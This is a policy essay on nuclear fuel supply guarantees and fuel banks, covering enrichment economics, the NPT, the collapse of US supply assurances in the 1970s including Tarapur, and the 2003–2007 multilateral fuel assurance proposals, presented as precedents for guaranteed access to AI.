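# Nuclear fuel supply guarantees and fuel banks as precedents for guaranteed access to AI

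## Why enrichment is sensitive and what a fuel supply guarantee is

A nuclear fuel supply guarantee is a promise that a country will get fuel for its reactors even if its normal supplier stops delivering for political reasons. Governments and international organisations have made or proposed such promises since the 1950s. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make the core material of a nuclear weapon. Countries that own such plants have therefore hoped that other countries would not build their own if they were sure of their fuel supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes and promotes peaceful nuclear use, has shared this hope.

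### From ore to reactor fuel

Uranium goes through four steps on its way to a reactor: mining, conversion, enrichment and fabrication. The ore may contain as little as 0.1% uranium. Mill workers crush it and leach the uranium out, usually with acid, to get a uranium oxide concentrate that is more than 80% uranium. A large reactor, with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts (MWe), needs about 200 tonnes of this concentrate a year, according to the *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body. The amount depends on the grade of the fuel and on how thoroughly the enrichment plant extracts the useful isotope. A conversion plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. After enrichment, a fabricator turns the hexafluoride into uranium dioxide powder, presses it into pellets and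 puts them into fuel assemblies, which have to fit one type of reactor core.

Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one by itself. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, though a few designs, such as the Canadian Candu, run on natural uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as low-enriched (LEU) below 20% and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or more. Weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

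All commercial enrichment plants today use centrifuges. An operator feeds the gas into a tall cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier molecules that carry uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades, passing the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one. Engineers call the depleted uranium left at the end "tails".

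### How much of the work is done at reactor grade

A power company usually supplies its own uranium and pays the plant for the effort of enriching it, which the industry counts in separative work units (SWU). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the formula in its *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Suppose that a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and produces P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails, and that x stands for the share of uranium-235 in each. Then:

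F / P = (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails)

SWU = P·V(x_product) + W·V(x_tails) − F·V(x_feed), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x) / x)

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as a batch becomes purer in either one, so the formula measures how much sorting the plant has done.

Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done while the uranium is still in the ordinary reactor range. The physicist John Holdren calculated the amounts in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), assuming natural uranium as the starting material and tails of 0.3%. A kilogram of 5% reactor-grade uranium takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.3 separative work units (SWU). A kilogram at 93%, the grade often cited as ideal for weapons, takes 232 kilograms and 202 SWU. Making that kilogram requires 19.7 kilograms of the 5% material, which takes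 143.6 SWU to produce, or 71% of the total. Enriching it from 5% to 93% takes only another 58 SWU.

This is because by the time the plant reaches 5%, it has discarded about 212 of the original 232 kilograms, nearly all of it uranium-238, so far less gas has to go through the machines from then on. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an expert group that the IAEA's Director General appointed in 2004, gives comparable fractions, with six-tenths of the work done by 3.5% and nine-tenths by 20%, a grade that research reactors use.

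A 1,000 MWe reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 5% LEU a year. By Holdren's figures, enriching that fuel takes 146,000 SWU, the yearly output of some 2,900 modern centrifuges. The same capacity could in theory enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 simple gun-type bombs, at 50 kilograms each, or roughly 30 of the more efficient implosion type. One gun-type bomb needs about 10,000 SWU, or 7% of what the reactor needs in a year, so a plant much too small to be useful to a power company can be large enough for a weapons programme. The IAEA's expert group thought that the centrifuges for one device would fit into a good-sized office conference room. These figures cover only enrichment. A state would still have to make the weapon, which Holdren writes would take Iran between a month and a year, according to respectable estimates.

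Inspectors can detect misuse at plants they know about. At a centrifuge plant declared to enrich uranium to 5% or less, the IAEA checks the uranium going in and out, visits the cascade halls at short notice and takes environmental samples, in which stray particles would show that someone had made a higher grade. But a declared plant can provide cover for a hidden one, because the trained staff, purchases of parts and traces of enriched uranium can all be attributed to it. The government can also expel the inspectors and leave the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on only three months' notice. Specialists call civilian technology that would shorten a state's path to a weapon "latent capability". A state can have it without breaking any rule or deciding whether to build a weapon.

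### Buying enrichment or building a plant

American reactor owners paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, up from $97.66 in 2024, according to the EIA. At the 2025 price, a year's enrichment for one 1,000 MWe reactor costs about $15.9 million.

The cost of a small plant is harder to estimate, because commercial firms build large ones. Power Magazine reported in 2026 that the enrichment company Urenco had invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant, which can produce 4.3 million SWU a year. That is roughly $1,160 per SWU of yearly capacity. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists budgets for two other American projects that come to about $600 and $920 per SWU, but neither company built its plant as planned, so the Urenco figure is safer to use.

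The table below applies it to a plant for one or two reactors. The figures assume a 7% interest rate, a 30-year term, and electricity use of 50 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| | One reactor | Two reactors |
|---|---|---|
| LEU needed per year | 20 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| Separative work per year | 146,000 SWU | 292,000 SWU |
| Cost of buying it, per year | $15.9 million | $31.7 million |
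| Cost of building a plant | $170 million | $340 million |
| Loan repayment, per year | $13.7 million | $27.4 million |
| Electricity, per year | $0.7–2.2 million | $1.5–4.4 million |

On these terms, loan repayments and electricity for a plant supplying one reactor come to between $14.4 and $15.9 million a year, before staff, guards, repairs and the development of the centrifuges. No newcomer would get these terms. *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* (Rothwell, 2009) showed that the established firms benefit from increasing returns to scale, meaning that each SWU costs less in a larger plant. Urenco's American plant is about thirty times the size of the one-reactor plant in the table. If the small plant cost twice as much per SWU, the repayments alone would be about $27 million a year.

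Centrifuges have narrowed the gap by allowing new entrants to compete at much smaller sizes than gaseous diffusion, the older and far more power-hungry method. The World Nuclear Association considers centrifuges economic below 2 million SWU a year, though 2 million SWU would still supply about 14 large reactors. Market prices also matter, and they vary a good deal. The spot price fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in March 2016, which would cut one reactor's yearly enrichment bill from $23 million to $9 million.

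Building an enrichment plant also takes years. Urenco started construction in New Mexico in 2006, produced its first enriched uranium there in 2010 and made its first delivery in 2012. It plans to start building its next plant on the same site in 2029 and to start production in 2032. A country without Urenco's experience would probably need longer, and would have to buy its fuel in the meantime.

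A country with one or two reactors therefore saves money by buying enrichment instead of doing its own. But enrichment makes up only about 5% of the total cost of nuclear electricity, so paying double for it would raise the cost of that electricity by about 5%. Some governments accept the extra cost. One reason is that they fear a cut-off, since a reactor without fuel produces no electricity but its owner still has to pay for it.

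### What Article IV of the NPT promises

In Article IV of the NPT, the parties affirm an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". In those two articles, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to pass on nuclear weapons, and the other parties agree not to acquire them. Article IV also commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The text does not mention enrichment by name.

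The IAEA's expert group concluded from the wording and negotiating history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that each party in good standing may choose its own fuel cycle, including national enrichment. In the group's view, confining enrichment to multinational plants would change the bargain on which the treaty rests. The group also noted that the right depends on a state keeping its commitments under Articles I and II. Much of the dispute comes from this condition, because a cascade hall built for reactor fuel looks much like one built for weapons, and anyone who distrusts a government's intentions can question whether Article IV covers its programme.

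The parties also disagree about the exchange of technology. By 2005 many states without nuclear weapons felt that supplier countries were not keeping their side of the treaty because they restricted exports of fuel-cycle equipment, and these states feared further limits on their Article IV rights. Suppliers that withhold centrifuges to prevent proliferation can appeal to the aims of Articles I and II. No text settles the matter, and a new rule would need the consent of the states it would restrict.

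### Four ways to secure fuel

Most reactor operators rely on long-term contracts. Urenco has more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, with contracts that run well into the 2030s and 2040s. Buyers can also spread their orders. Over two years, one Finnish plant bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. But buyers have few enrichers to choose from. In 2022 Russia's Rosatom, Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano held nearly all of the world's enrichment capacity, and Rosatom alone held 44%. A contract also does not bind the supplier's government, which has to approve the export and may refuse.

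Other suppliers can promise to step in if a customer loses its supplier. The 2005 expert group described three forms of this promise: enrichment companies could reserve capacity for the customer, a consortium of governments could guarantee supply, or the IAEA could act as guarantor, backed by supplier countries. The IAEA version would apply only if a contract had failed for non-commercial reasons. Such an arrangement, sometimes called a virtual fuel bank, disturbs the market very little because nobody has to set up a separate stock. The drawback is that the uranium stays in the countries that a worried buyer trusts least. An IAEA guarantee would also need approval from the agency's Board of Governors, so the buyer would be dealing with 35 governments instead of one or a few.

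A fuel bank in the ordinary sense is a physical reserve of LEU, which can be kept as hexafluoride, pellets or finished assemblies. Hexafluoride is easy to store and transport and suits almost any customer, but it is also the easiest form to enrich further. Pellets and finished assemblies are harder to enrich further, but they fit only certain reactors. The IAEA's reserve in Kazakhstan holds up to 90 tonnes of hexafluoride, so a country that drew on it would still have to find a fabricator willing to turn it into fuel. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that assurances should cover nuclear fuel and not only LEU, and that LEU banks should serve only as a back-up to the existing market. A bank would then be a supplier of last resort, which a state may use only when the market and all other arrangements have failed.

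Finally, a state can buy a share in a foreign plant without receiving its technology. In Eurodif, a consortium from the 1970s, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran financed one plant in France. Each partner was entitled to output in proportion to its investment, but only France held the sensitive technology. In Urenco, all three founding countries had access to the centrifuge designs. The expert group rated the Eurodif model higher for non-proliferation, but expected it to appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel and cared little about technology or management. Shareholders also carry a commercial risk. Italy had committed to 23% of Eurodif's production, and when its reactor programme fell behind, it still had to take and pay for uranium it could not use. The plant also remains on the host's territory, under the host's export rules.

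Only the promise to step in and the physical reserve are supply guarantees in the strict sense. A contract or a share makes delivery more likely, but it provides no other source of fuel if the supplier's government blocks delivery.

### The bargain and its two versions

Under a fuel supply guarantee, suppliers promise to provide a state with fuel regardless of political disputes with it, as long as it keeps its non-proliferation commitments. In return, the state does without its own enrichment plant.

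In the formal version, the state makes a binding commitment not to enrich uranium. The IAEA's expert group expected this of any recipient in a voluntary scheme, at least for the duration of the supply contract. The recipient would also accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider information and access. Other states can check whether it keeps such a promise, though the group did not settle where permitted research ends and forbidden development begins. The difficulty is getting a state to make the promise, since it has to set aside a right that existing enrichers still use.

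Under the looser version, the state keeps its right to enrich, and the suppliers count on the guarantee to remove one of its reasons for doing so. How well this works depends on those reasons. Apart from weapons, the group listed four possible motives: less dependence on foreign suppliers, bad experience with them in the past, national prestige and industrial spin-offs, and the prospect of producing more cheaply than existing plants. It judged that an outside guarantee would address dependence and bad experience, but that prestige would call for other inducements, not necessarily nuclear ones. It did not expect even a very lucrative offer to dissuade every country bent on proliferation. The looser version is easier to accept because the state gives up no rights. Its effect is hard to measure, however, since most countries that have never built an enrichment plant had no plan to build one.

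## The American fuel supply guarantee and its breakdown in the 1970s

### Atoms for Peace and the American near-monopoly

In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that countries hand ownership and control of their civil nuclear activities to an international agency, but nothing came of it. President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) to the UN General Assembly. According to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), he suggested that the nuclear nations turn over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new body, the IAEA, which could share them with other countries for peaceful uses such as agriculture and medicine. This would have been a kind of fuel bank, though its main purpose was disarmament. Eisenhower wanted the Soviet and American stocks to shrink until neither side had enough for a surprise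 knock-out blow, according to *Looking back* by David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then spent more than twenty years on its staff. When the agency opened in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it seemed likely to be achieved soon.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the US Atomic Energy Commission sell enrichment to foreign customers whose governments had signed an agreement for cooperation with Washington. Lawyers now usually call this a 123 agreement, after the section of the Act that requires it. In 1964 Congress allowed the Commission to offer enrichment under long-term contracts, starting in 1969.

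In the early 1970s only the United States sold uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale, according to a 1975 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Commission had three gaseous diffusion plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, which the government had built for defence. Foreign customers paid $381 million of its $542 million in enrichment revenue in the 1974 fiscal year, although $270 million of the foreign total came from special advance sales to Japan. Congress was then considering whether to raise the ceiling on exports to the European Atomic Energy Community from 215,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the amount needed to fuel 35,000 megawatts of reactors.

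The Commission offered foreign buyers fuel for as long as it expected their reactors to run, on the same terms it gave American utilities. The cooperation agreements also promised "equitable access" to American enrichment, and officials had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served. This came close to a supply guarantee, but it depended on one government, with no backup supplier.

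The law required the Commission to set charges that would recover the government's costs over a reasonable period. At the 1974 price of $42.10 per SWU, enrichment for a 1,000 MW reactor cost about $4.2 million a year. A competitor would have had to finance a new plant, and a new American diffusion plant was estimated to cost $3 billion.

### The order book closes

In May 1973 the Commission changed its contracts so that it could forecast demand more reliably. Customers had previously needed to give only about a year's notice, but now they had to sign eight years before their first delivery and commit to at least ten years of supply. Under the transitional rules, customers who wanted deliveries to start between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

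The deadline set off a rush of requests. At the end of May the Commission's Brussels office expected European requests for only seven reactors, and a month later it had 33. By the deadline the Commission had signed contracts for reactors with a combined capacity of 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. Its plants could support about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it ran them differently and fed in more natural uranium, so demand exceeded supply by at least 44,000 megawatts. Its rules barred it from selling more than it could produce. It had already stopped signing new contracts on 9 June, apart from a few that President Nixon had promised to Middle Eastern governments.

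The Commission then had to decide who would get the remaining capacity. Allocating it strictly in order of application would have given Japan, which had applied early, nearly everything it asked for and Western Europe almost nothing. After consulting the State Department, the Commission moved six contracts away from Japan, giving five to France, West Germany and Spain and one to Puerto Rico's utility. It also gave priority to Mexico and Yugoslavia because of earlier commitments made through the IAEA. The following table shows the effect, calculated from the GAO's figures.

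| Customers | Requests pending | Firm contracts under first come, first served | Firm contracts signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Western Europe | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Japan | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Others | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 93 | 46 | 48 |

The other 45 requests, all foreign, received conditional contracts. These would take effect only if American regulators approved the reuse of plutonium from spent fuel in reactors, which would have freed enrichment capacity. On 6 August 1974, three days before he left office, Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers regardless of that decision, and American embassies passed the assurance on to the customers' governments. The regulators never approved the reuse of plutonium, because President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977.

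The government had little means of keeping Nixon's promise. The Commission was taking no more long-term orders and expected private companies to build the next enrichment plants, but no company had made a firm commitment. The one group studying a diffusion plant had lost two of its three members, mainly for financial reasons. The government did have a stockpile of enriched uranium, which the GAO considered a stopgap. A memo to President Ford, now in the Ford Library, estimated that the country would need about ten more plants over twenty years.

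The way the Commission allocated contracts also damaged confidence in American supply. One reason the GAO listed for the first-come, first-served policy was that favoring some customers would weaken American assurances of dependability. In June 1974, while 93 other requests were waiting, the Commission signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them. This benefited those three countries but showed other customers that a place in the queue depended on American foreign policy.

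### India's test and the 1978 Act

The closure was due to plant capacity, but the next restrictions arose from concern about nuclear weapons. On 18 May 1974 India had set off a nuclear device at Pokharan in Rajasthan, which it described as a peaceful explosion with possible uses in mining and earth-moving. The plutonium came from Cirus, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, and Cirus was not under IAEA inspection. Canada considered the test a breach of its supply agreement, but India denied that it was.

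Other governments reacted mildly to the test at first. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), it became much more important later because it cast doubt on export controls just as the oil crisis seemed about to spread nuclear power around the world. Reports also emerged that France and West Germany were about to sell reprocessing and enrichment technology to countries outside the NPT. About fifteen exporting governments began meeting in London in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1977, they agreed to restrain sales of such technology, and in practice authorised sales stopped altogether.

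Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country without nuclear weapons could now generally receive American nuclear exports only if it accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, including material unconnected with the United States. Inspection of new supplies had to be permanent. Most existing agreements already required American consent before a customer reprocessed American fuel, and the Act extended this requirement to material produced with American equipment. Customers expected Washington to decide each request separately and strictly.

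The Act applied these conditions to existing agreements and called for nearly all of them to be renegotiated. NPT members had already accepted full inspection, so the main new requirement added nothing to their obligations. Several of them still resented the Act because they saw the United States changing agreed contracts and threatening to stop deliveries to anyone who objected. Switzerland, for example, had trouble getting consent to reprocess its spent fuel. The Act cut off supplies to India, which refused full inspection.

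### Tarapur

Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay, was India's first nuclear power station. General Electric supplied its two boiling water reactors, which together produced about 380 MW. France had offered reactors without inspection. India chose the American ones, which came with partial inspection, because the US Export-Import Bank offered a favourable loan, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a study published by the Wilson Center.

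The United States and India signed the Tarapur agreement on 8 August 1963, and the IAEA later reprinted it in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). For thirty years, the United States would sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for the Tarapur station, up to a net total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. In return, India agreed to fuel the station only with this uranium or material produced from it. India could hold only enough for a full reactor load and efficient operation, so it could not build up a large reserve against a cut-off. It also accepted inspection of the station, stating in the agreement that it did so because all the fuel would be American. The United States could suspend the agreement if India broke the inspection terms, but the ten articles set out no remedy for India if deliveries stopped.

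The Pokharan plutonium had not come from Tarapur, and the 1963 agreement did not require India to open its other plants to inspection, but the 1978 Act did. After a grace period of roughly two years, exports could continue only if the President overrode the new rule and Congress let his decision stand. In 1980 Carter approved two applications to send about 38 tons of LEU to Tarapur, and in September the Senate let the shipments go ahead by a margin of two votes.

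This allowed only one consignment to go ahead. In April 1981 Indian MPs questioned their foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, about a reported American decision to end the agreement (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply*, 1981). Rao maintained that the United States had undertaken to supply the station for the full period. In October 1982 he told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1982), that the Americans were unable to supply the fuel. In July the United States had proposed that France take over if India agreed. The first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

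The change of supplier kept the reactors running but left a dispute over the spent fuel, from which India wanted to extract plutonium. India claimed that after 1993 it would be free to use that plutonium for any purpose. The Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, argued in its brief *Tarapur* that the United States could forbid the extraction and could also suspend deliveries through France, which it described as America's delegate under the agreement. On that reading, changing suppliers had not ended American control over India's fuel supply.

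When the agreement expired in October 1993, France stopped as well. It had joined the NPT the year before and now also demanded inspection of all Indian facilities, as Kanavi (1993) reported in *Business India*. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) quoted Indian atomic energy officials who saw the decision as a ploy to make India sign the NPT. India did not have a large enrichment plant, so it planned to run Tarapur partly on plutonium from its own spent fuel, a use that American policy had aimed to discourage. It had tested some of this mixed fuel in Cirus and hoped to use it on a large scale in 1995, when, according to Kanavi, its stock of LEU would run out.

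China and later Russia supplied LEU after that, though not always enough. By early 2009 both reactors had been running at half power for many months, because India could not buy uranium on the world market. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its restrictions on India in September 2008, and Russia's fuel company TVEL then signed a contract to supply fuel for several years, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* (2009).

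Tarapur is the clearest case of a government failing to honour a long-term fuel promise, but it is unusual because India had tested a nuclear device and stayed outside the NPT, and few other customers had their supply cut off completely. Other countries, each for its own reasons, replaced the United States as supplier and kept the station running. India did not join the NPT or accept full inspection to get the fuel back.

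### Urenco, Eurodif and the customers' response

Other customers had been looking for alternatives to American enrichment before the 1974 closure, so it cannot have caused Urenco or Eurodif. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. France and several partners set up Eurodif in 1973, and Iran bought in two years later.

Europeans already wanted independence from American supply while American enrichment contracts were still on offer. In March 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission's Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest in these contracts. Utilities wanted to stay free to order from Urenco and Eurodif as soon as those were ready, and the Commission's new requirement to sign eight years ahead put them off further. The Soviet Union was also offering enrichment to Western Europe and Japan at slightly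 lower prices and on more flexible terms.

The GAO thought no one could completely explain the rush in the opposite direction in June. Urenco's schedule was slipping, which may account for the German and British requests. After the 1973 oil embargo, France planned 50,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1985, more than its share of Eurodif could fuel, and it may not have wanted to buy much more from the Soviet Union. European utilities were probably hedging against delays in their own projects, and the order book closed when those projects looked least certain.

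The closure probably helped the European plants find customers, because anyone who needed a new contract for the 1980s had to look outside the United States or wait for an American plant that nobody had agreed to build. The GAO wrote that the announcement "may have further encouraged" foreign suppliers. It warned that the United States stood to lose both sales and influence over other countries' nuclear policies. By 2022, none of the four companies that held nearly all the world's enrichment capacity was American.

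There is less evidence that the closure drove customers to build national plants. The 78 foreign requests pending in 1974 came from 17 countries. Nine of them, including South Korea, Spain, Mexico and Taiwan, never built an enrichment plant. France, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were already committed to Eurodif or Urenco. The other four were Brazil, Iran, Japan and South Africa. Brazil turned to West Germany for enrichment technology in 1975, while South Africa had started its programme before the closure.

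The expected shortage did not occur. Orders for new reactors in most Western countries fell sharply by the early 1980s, and enrichment became easy to buy. Some customers who had feared a shortage ended up with more fuel than they needed, as Italy did with its share of Eurodif.

### Two international reviews

Carter's administration hoped a joint technical study would win other governments over to its new policy. In October 1977 Carter opened the study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), in Washington. It ran until February 1980 under Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and 66 countries took part in at least some of its 133 meetings. Carter wanted it to show that burying spent fuel as waste carried less risk of proliferation than reprocessing it for plutonium.

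The study's participants declined to single out any fuel cycle as more dangerous than the others, concluding that a country's decision to acquire weapons is political and does not depend on which cycle it uses. Fischer found this sensible, though he noted the objection that reprocessing, unlike burying spent fuel, yields material usable in weapons. A leak at Urenco's Dutch plant in Almelo also weakened the American case. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a subcontractor there, had gone home with the plant's designs and a list of suppliers, which suggested that enrichment might be the easier way to get a bomb. In any case, Congress had passed the 1978 Act long before the study finished.

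INFCE led to further talks on fuel supply. In June 1980 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply to advise on how countries could get nuclear materials, equipment and services on a more predictable, long-term basis, consistent with non-proliferation. About 50 states attended. One working group drafted principles of cooperation, and another looked at emergency and back-up mechanisms for customers who lost their supply. The second group had a proposal from Yugoslavia, and IAEA staff described four possible designs. According to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982), the committee saw "good prospects" for an agreed text on principles after its fifth session, in April 1982.

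It never produced one. The members had agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus, and they disagreed about the conditions a buyer should meet. The main suppliers wanted at least inspection of everything they sold and of any material produced with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries insisted on inspection of all nuclear activities in the buyer's country. Buyers outside the NPT wanted as few restrictions as possible, and some would have been happy with no inspection. NPT members did not object to inspection, but they wanted protection from suppliers that changed their terms mid-contract, as the United States had done. No back-up mechanism could satisfy all of them, because its rules would have had to state who was entitled to fuel.

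In its 2005 review of these efforts, the IAEA's expert group wrote that countries that reprocessed spent fuel also differed from those that did not. The group named the dispute over conditions as the main cause of failure, and added that much of the momentum disappeared when the industrial countries cut back their reactor programmes. Fuel was plentiful, so buyers had less need of a guarantee and suppliers had less reason to make concessions for one. The committee stopped work in 1987, and a UN conference on nuclear cooperation failed the same year.

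By 1995 most countries could buy fuel without difficulty if they accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. Among importers, only India, Israel and Pakistan still refused. This inspection requirement, which had divided the committee, had become normal practice, although the committee's members had never agreed on it or on what a supplier owed in return.

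## Proposals of 2003–2010 to trade assured fuel for no national enrichment

### Why suppliers returned to the idea

Reactor fuel was still easy to buy in 2003, so customers had no new reason to ask for a guarantee. The IAEA and the supplier governments now pushed for guarantees because they had learned that enrichment technology was spreading without their consent.

A. Q. Khan, who had taken Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, later sold the technology abroad. President George W. Bush described his network in *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2004). It had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with centrifuge designs and components and, in some cases, complete machines. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and a computer company in Dubai handled the money and shipping. German and Italian authorities stopped a ship bound for Libya and found containers of centrifuge parts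 on board. Libya then agreed to end its nuclear weapons programme, but Iran kept its enrichment plants, which had become public in 2002, and said they were for reactor fuel. RFE/RL reported in *Iran* (2006) that Iran's insistence on its own fuel cycle had revived interest in an international fuel bank.

Many governments also expected a boom in reactor building. According to UNIDIR's 2009 study, about 25 countries without nuclear power were considering it or had decided to adopt it. Any of them might one day want to enrich its own fuel.

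### One rule for everyone, or a line between states

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, made the first of the new proposals in October 2003, in an Economist article, *Towards a Safer World*. He pointed out that the NPT allowed a state to own enrichment plants and even weapons-grade material, and that most experts thought such a state could make a weapon within months. He wanted civilian programmes to enrich and reprocess only in plants under multinational control, and legitimate users to be assured of supply. His framework would include the nuclear-weapon states and the countries outside the NPT, and no country could withdraw from it. He also called for a timetable for nuclear disarmament. He did not say who would guarantee the fuel or what would trigger delivery.

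Four months later, Bush called the same gap in the treaty a loophole, but proposed closing it only to newcomers. The leading nuclear exporters would ensure "reliable access at reasonable cost" to fuel for states that "renounce enrichment and reprocessing". The 40 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would refuse to sell equipment for either process to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. Bush did not name a backup supplier. Existing enrichers would give up nothing, while a country without a plant would lose the chance to buy one even if it had a perfect inspection record.

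ElBaradei repeated his call for multinational control the next day, in an article that the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation republished. In 2005 he suggested a five-year moratorium on new fuel-cycle plants anywhere while governments negotiated, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear chief pushes sea change*, but governments did not adopt it.

The IAEA expert group he had appointed in 2004 also doubted that a binding rule was possible any time soon. It thought states without nuclear weapons would probably accept one only if it applied to all states and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps towards disarmament. The group therefore recommended starting with stronger commercial contracts and voluntary supply guarantees.

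### The supplier schemes

UNIDIR counted twelve proposals between September 2005 and June 2007, nearly all from current or would-be suppliers. The plans for Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk and for the fuel bank now in Kazakhstan date from the same period. The table compares the other main schemes.

| Scheme | Who guarantees supply | What triggers it | What the recipient gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
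| Expert group, February 2005 | Enrichment companies, a group of governments, or the IAEA | A contract fails for non-commercial reasons | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, at least while the contract runs |
| American reserve, September 2005 | US government | A disruption in supply | At first, enrichment and reprocessing |
| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, February 2006 | A consortium of states with advanced nuclear industries | None: a permanent fuel service | At first, enrichment and reprocessing |
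| World Nuclear Association, May 2006 | Enrichment companies jointly, then government stocks | A political cut-off | Enrichment, by a formal commitment |
| Six-country concept, June 2006 | Other suppliers, found through the IAEA, then national reserves | A cut-off for reasons other than commerce, technical faults or proliferation | Nothing formally, but it must not be pursuing "sensitive" activities |
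| British guarantee, September 2006 | The supplier's government, with the IAEA as judge | A cut-off for reasons other than commerce or proliferation | No enrichment rights |
| German plant, May 2007 | A company on land that the IAEA administers | An ordinary purchase, with a reserve for political cut-offs | Nothing |

The World Nuclear Association's plan came from a working group that included the four main enrichment companies, Areva, Tekhsnabeksport, Urenco and USEC. If political pressure forced one of them to stop deliveries, the others would supply the shortfall in equal shares. The companies expected compensation for the stocks or spare capacity this would require. But the plan did not bind their governments, which could still block exports of the replacement fuel.

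France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States tried to fix this in their Concept for a Multilateral Mechanism for Reliable Access to Nuclear Fuel. A customer that had lost its supplier would go to the IAEA, which would first rule out a commercial or technical cause. The agency would then check that the country accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, had the Additional Protocol in force, met safety and security standards, and was not pursuing "sensitive" fuel-cycle activities, a term the governments did not define. If the country passed, the IAEA would help it find another supplier. The six governments would "endeavor to allow" such exports and, in principle, not oppose one another's, but only as far as their national laws permitted, so a law like the American Act of 1978 could still have stopped a delivery. Energy Daily reported that Sergei Kiriyenko, the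 head of Russia's nuclear agency, called the mechanism "interesting, but dangerous" for the global market.

The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a Bush administration initiative, offered customers more because suppliers would not only provide reactors and fuel but also take responsibility for the spent fuel, a service that customers could not easily buy. But American law limited the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada to 63,000 tonnes of spent fuel, and existing American reactors would discharge at least 100,000. Taking foreign fuel as well depended on new reprocessing methods and a new type of reactor, which UNIDIR thought would probably take several decades to develop commercially.

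The partnership may even have encouraged interest in enrichment. It divided countries into suppliers and customers, and some countries without enrichment plants feared they would soon lose the chance to become suppliers. UNIDIR reported that Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa had expressed interest in enriching uranium themselves, though it did not attribute this to the partnership alone.

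Germany wanted to add a supplier that no single state controlled. A group of interested states would invite companies to finance and run an enrichment plant on territory whose administration the host country had ceded to the IAEA. The German planners wanted a politically stable host with good infrastructure and no enrichment of its own. The agency would license and inspect the plant and control the release of uranium under fixed criteria. Only the centrifuge supplier could enter the parts of the plant that held the machines, so the other partners would not learn how to build them. The plant would sell to any qualifying customer and might also keep a reserve for political emergencies. States that took part would remain free to develop their own enrichment. Nobody built the plant.

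### The British guarantee

In September 2006 Britain proposed "enrichment bonds" to deal with the risk that a supplier's government would refuse an export licence. The supplier's government would consent in advance by signing an agreement with the customer's government, with the IAEA as co-signatory. It could then withhold a licence only if the IAEA found that the customer had broken its non-proliferation obligations. Germany and the Netherlands, Britain's partners in Urenco, supported the idea, which Britain later renamed the Nuclear Fuel Assurance.

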